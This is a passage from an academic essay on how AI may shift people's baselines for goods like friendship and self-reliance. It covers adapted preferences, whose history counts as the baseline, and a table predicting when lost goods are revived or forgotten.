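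The trial would have to be long enough for people to develop some skill. After a month at a potter's wheel, a beginner has made mostly collapsed pots and can't yet tell much about the craft. Experience can also change what a person values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike a poet's life if he lived it. It is unclear whether his earlier or his later view should count. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematical pattern of changing preferences can describe manipulation or welcome help, depending on the story that goes with it. Identifying adaptation therefore requires knowing how the preferences changed, as well as the pattern they followed.

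### Whose past counts

Life before AI varied from person to person. In 1900, a bachelor with a private income may have had all the solitude he wanted, while a mother of nine living in two rooms had none. A settler could call himself self-reliant even though his wife did half the work. Alleway and colleagues warn that baselines often follow the standards of the dominant group and that some people's stories are better represented in archives than others. An AI system that reconstructed past friendship from published letters would mostly learn about people who had the time and education to write them.

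The starting date matters too. Alleway and colleagues describe what the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose called "The Year Zero", the habit of starting history at colonial settlement, which ignores how Indigenous people cared for the land before then. Choosing 2022 as the baseline for friendship would be a much milder case of the same error, because people already conducted much of their friendships through phones and ranked feeds by then.

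Schmer-Galunder argues that affected communities should have more say in interpreting their values, which AI developers now largely do for them. This would help with the bias, but Robeyns points out that democratically chosen lists of goods are vulnerable to adaptation. A group with low expectations may leave out a good because its members think they could never have it. Consulting people who still practise the good, as well as people who never had the chance, would reduce both problems.

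### When people forget how bad things were

Baselines can also shift upwards. People who have always had an AI system to explain a medical letter may not know what it was like to wait three weeks for someone to explain it. They may give AI too little credit and be too quick to restrict it for the sake of self-reliance. When they picture self-reliance, they may leave out the farmer who died because he could not reach a doctor.

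Burchardt followed people's incomes over ten years and found that people adapted strongly to a rise in income but much less to a fall. If the same is true of other goods, people who live through both changes will probably stop appreciating what they gained from AI before they stop missing what they lost to it. Their grandchildren will have experienced neither change, so this difference cannot protect the lost good for long.

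A rise in one standard can also harm a different good. Someone used to an AI companion that is never tired, late or bored may come to expect more patience from human friends, find them disappointing and see them less. Researchers who asked people only what they had lost would miss this, so they should also ask what has improved.

### Predictions for different kinds of good

The predictions below apply only if the good has declined. A good counts as recorded if ordinary people can easily find out how much of it there used to be or what it was like. A good is practised somewhere if some group still does it well enough to teach others. Researchers would need their own measurements from before the decline to test the predictions about unrecorded goods.

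| Recorded? | Good substitute? | Practised? | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Somewhere | Young people know about the loss, and many ask for the good back | Young people who know the records and the practitioners still call the low level normal |
| Yes | No | Nowhere | People ask for it, but revival is slow because nobody can teach it | People revive it quickly from records alone |
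| Yes | Yes | Somewhere | Most people accept the substitute, while a minority keeps the good going and attracts newcomers | The minority dies out although outsiders can see and join it |
| Yes | Yes | Nowhere | People know the good as history and seldom ask for it | People born after the loss ask for it as often as those who remember it |
| No | No | Somewhere | Outsiders feel a lack, and ask for the good once they meet people who have it | Meeting practitioners does not change what outsiders ask for |
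| No | No | Nowhere | People complain of a lack but ask for other things to fill it | People born after the loss describe the good accurately and ask for it |
| No | Yes | Somewhere | The good survives inside the group, and few outsiders ask for it | Outsiders who have never met the group ask for it as often as members do |
| No | Yes | Nowhere | Within two or three generations, few people know of the good or ask for it | Knowledge and demand stay as high among people born after the loss as among those who lived through it |
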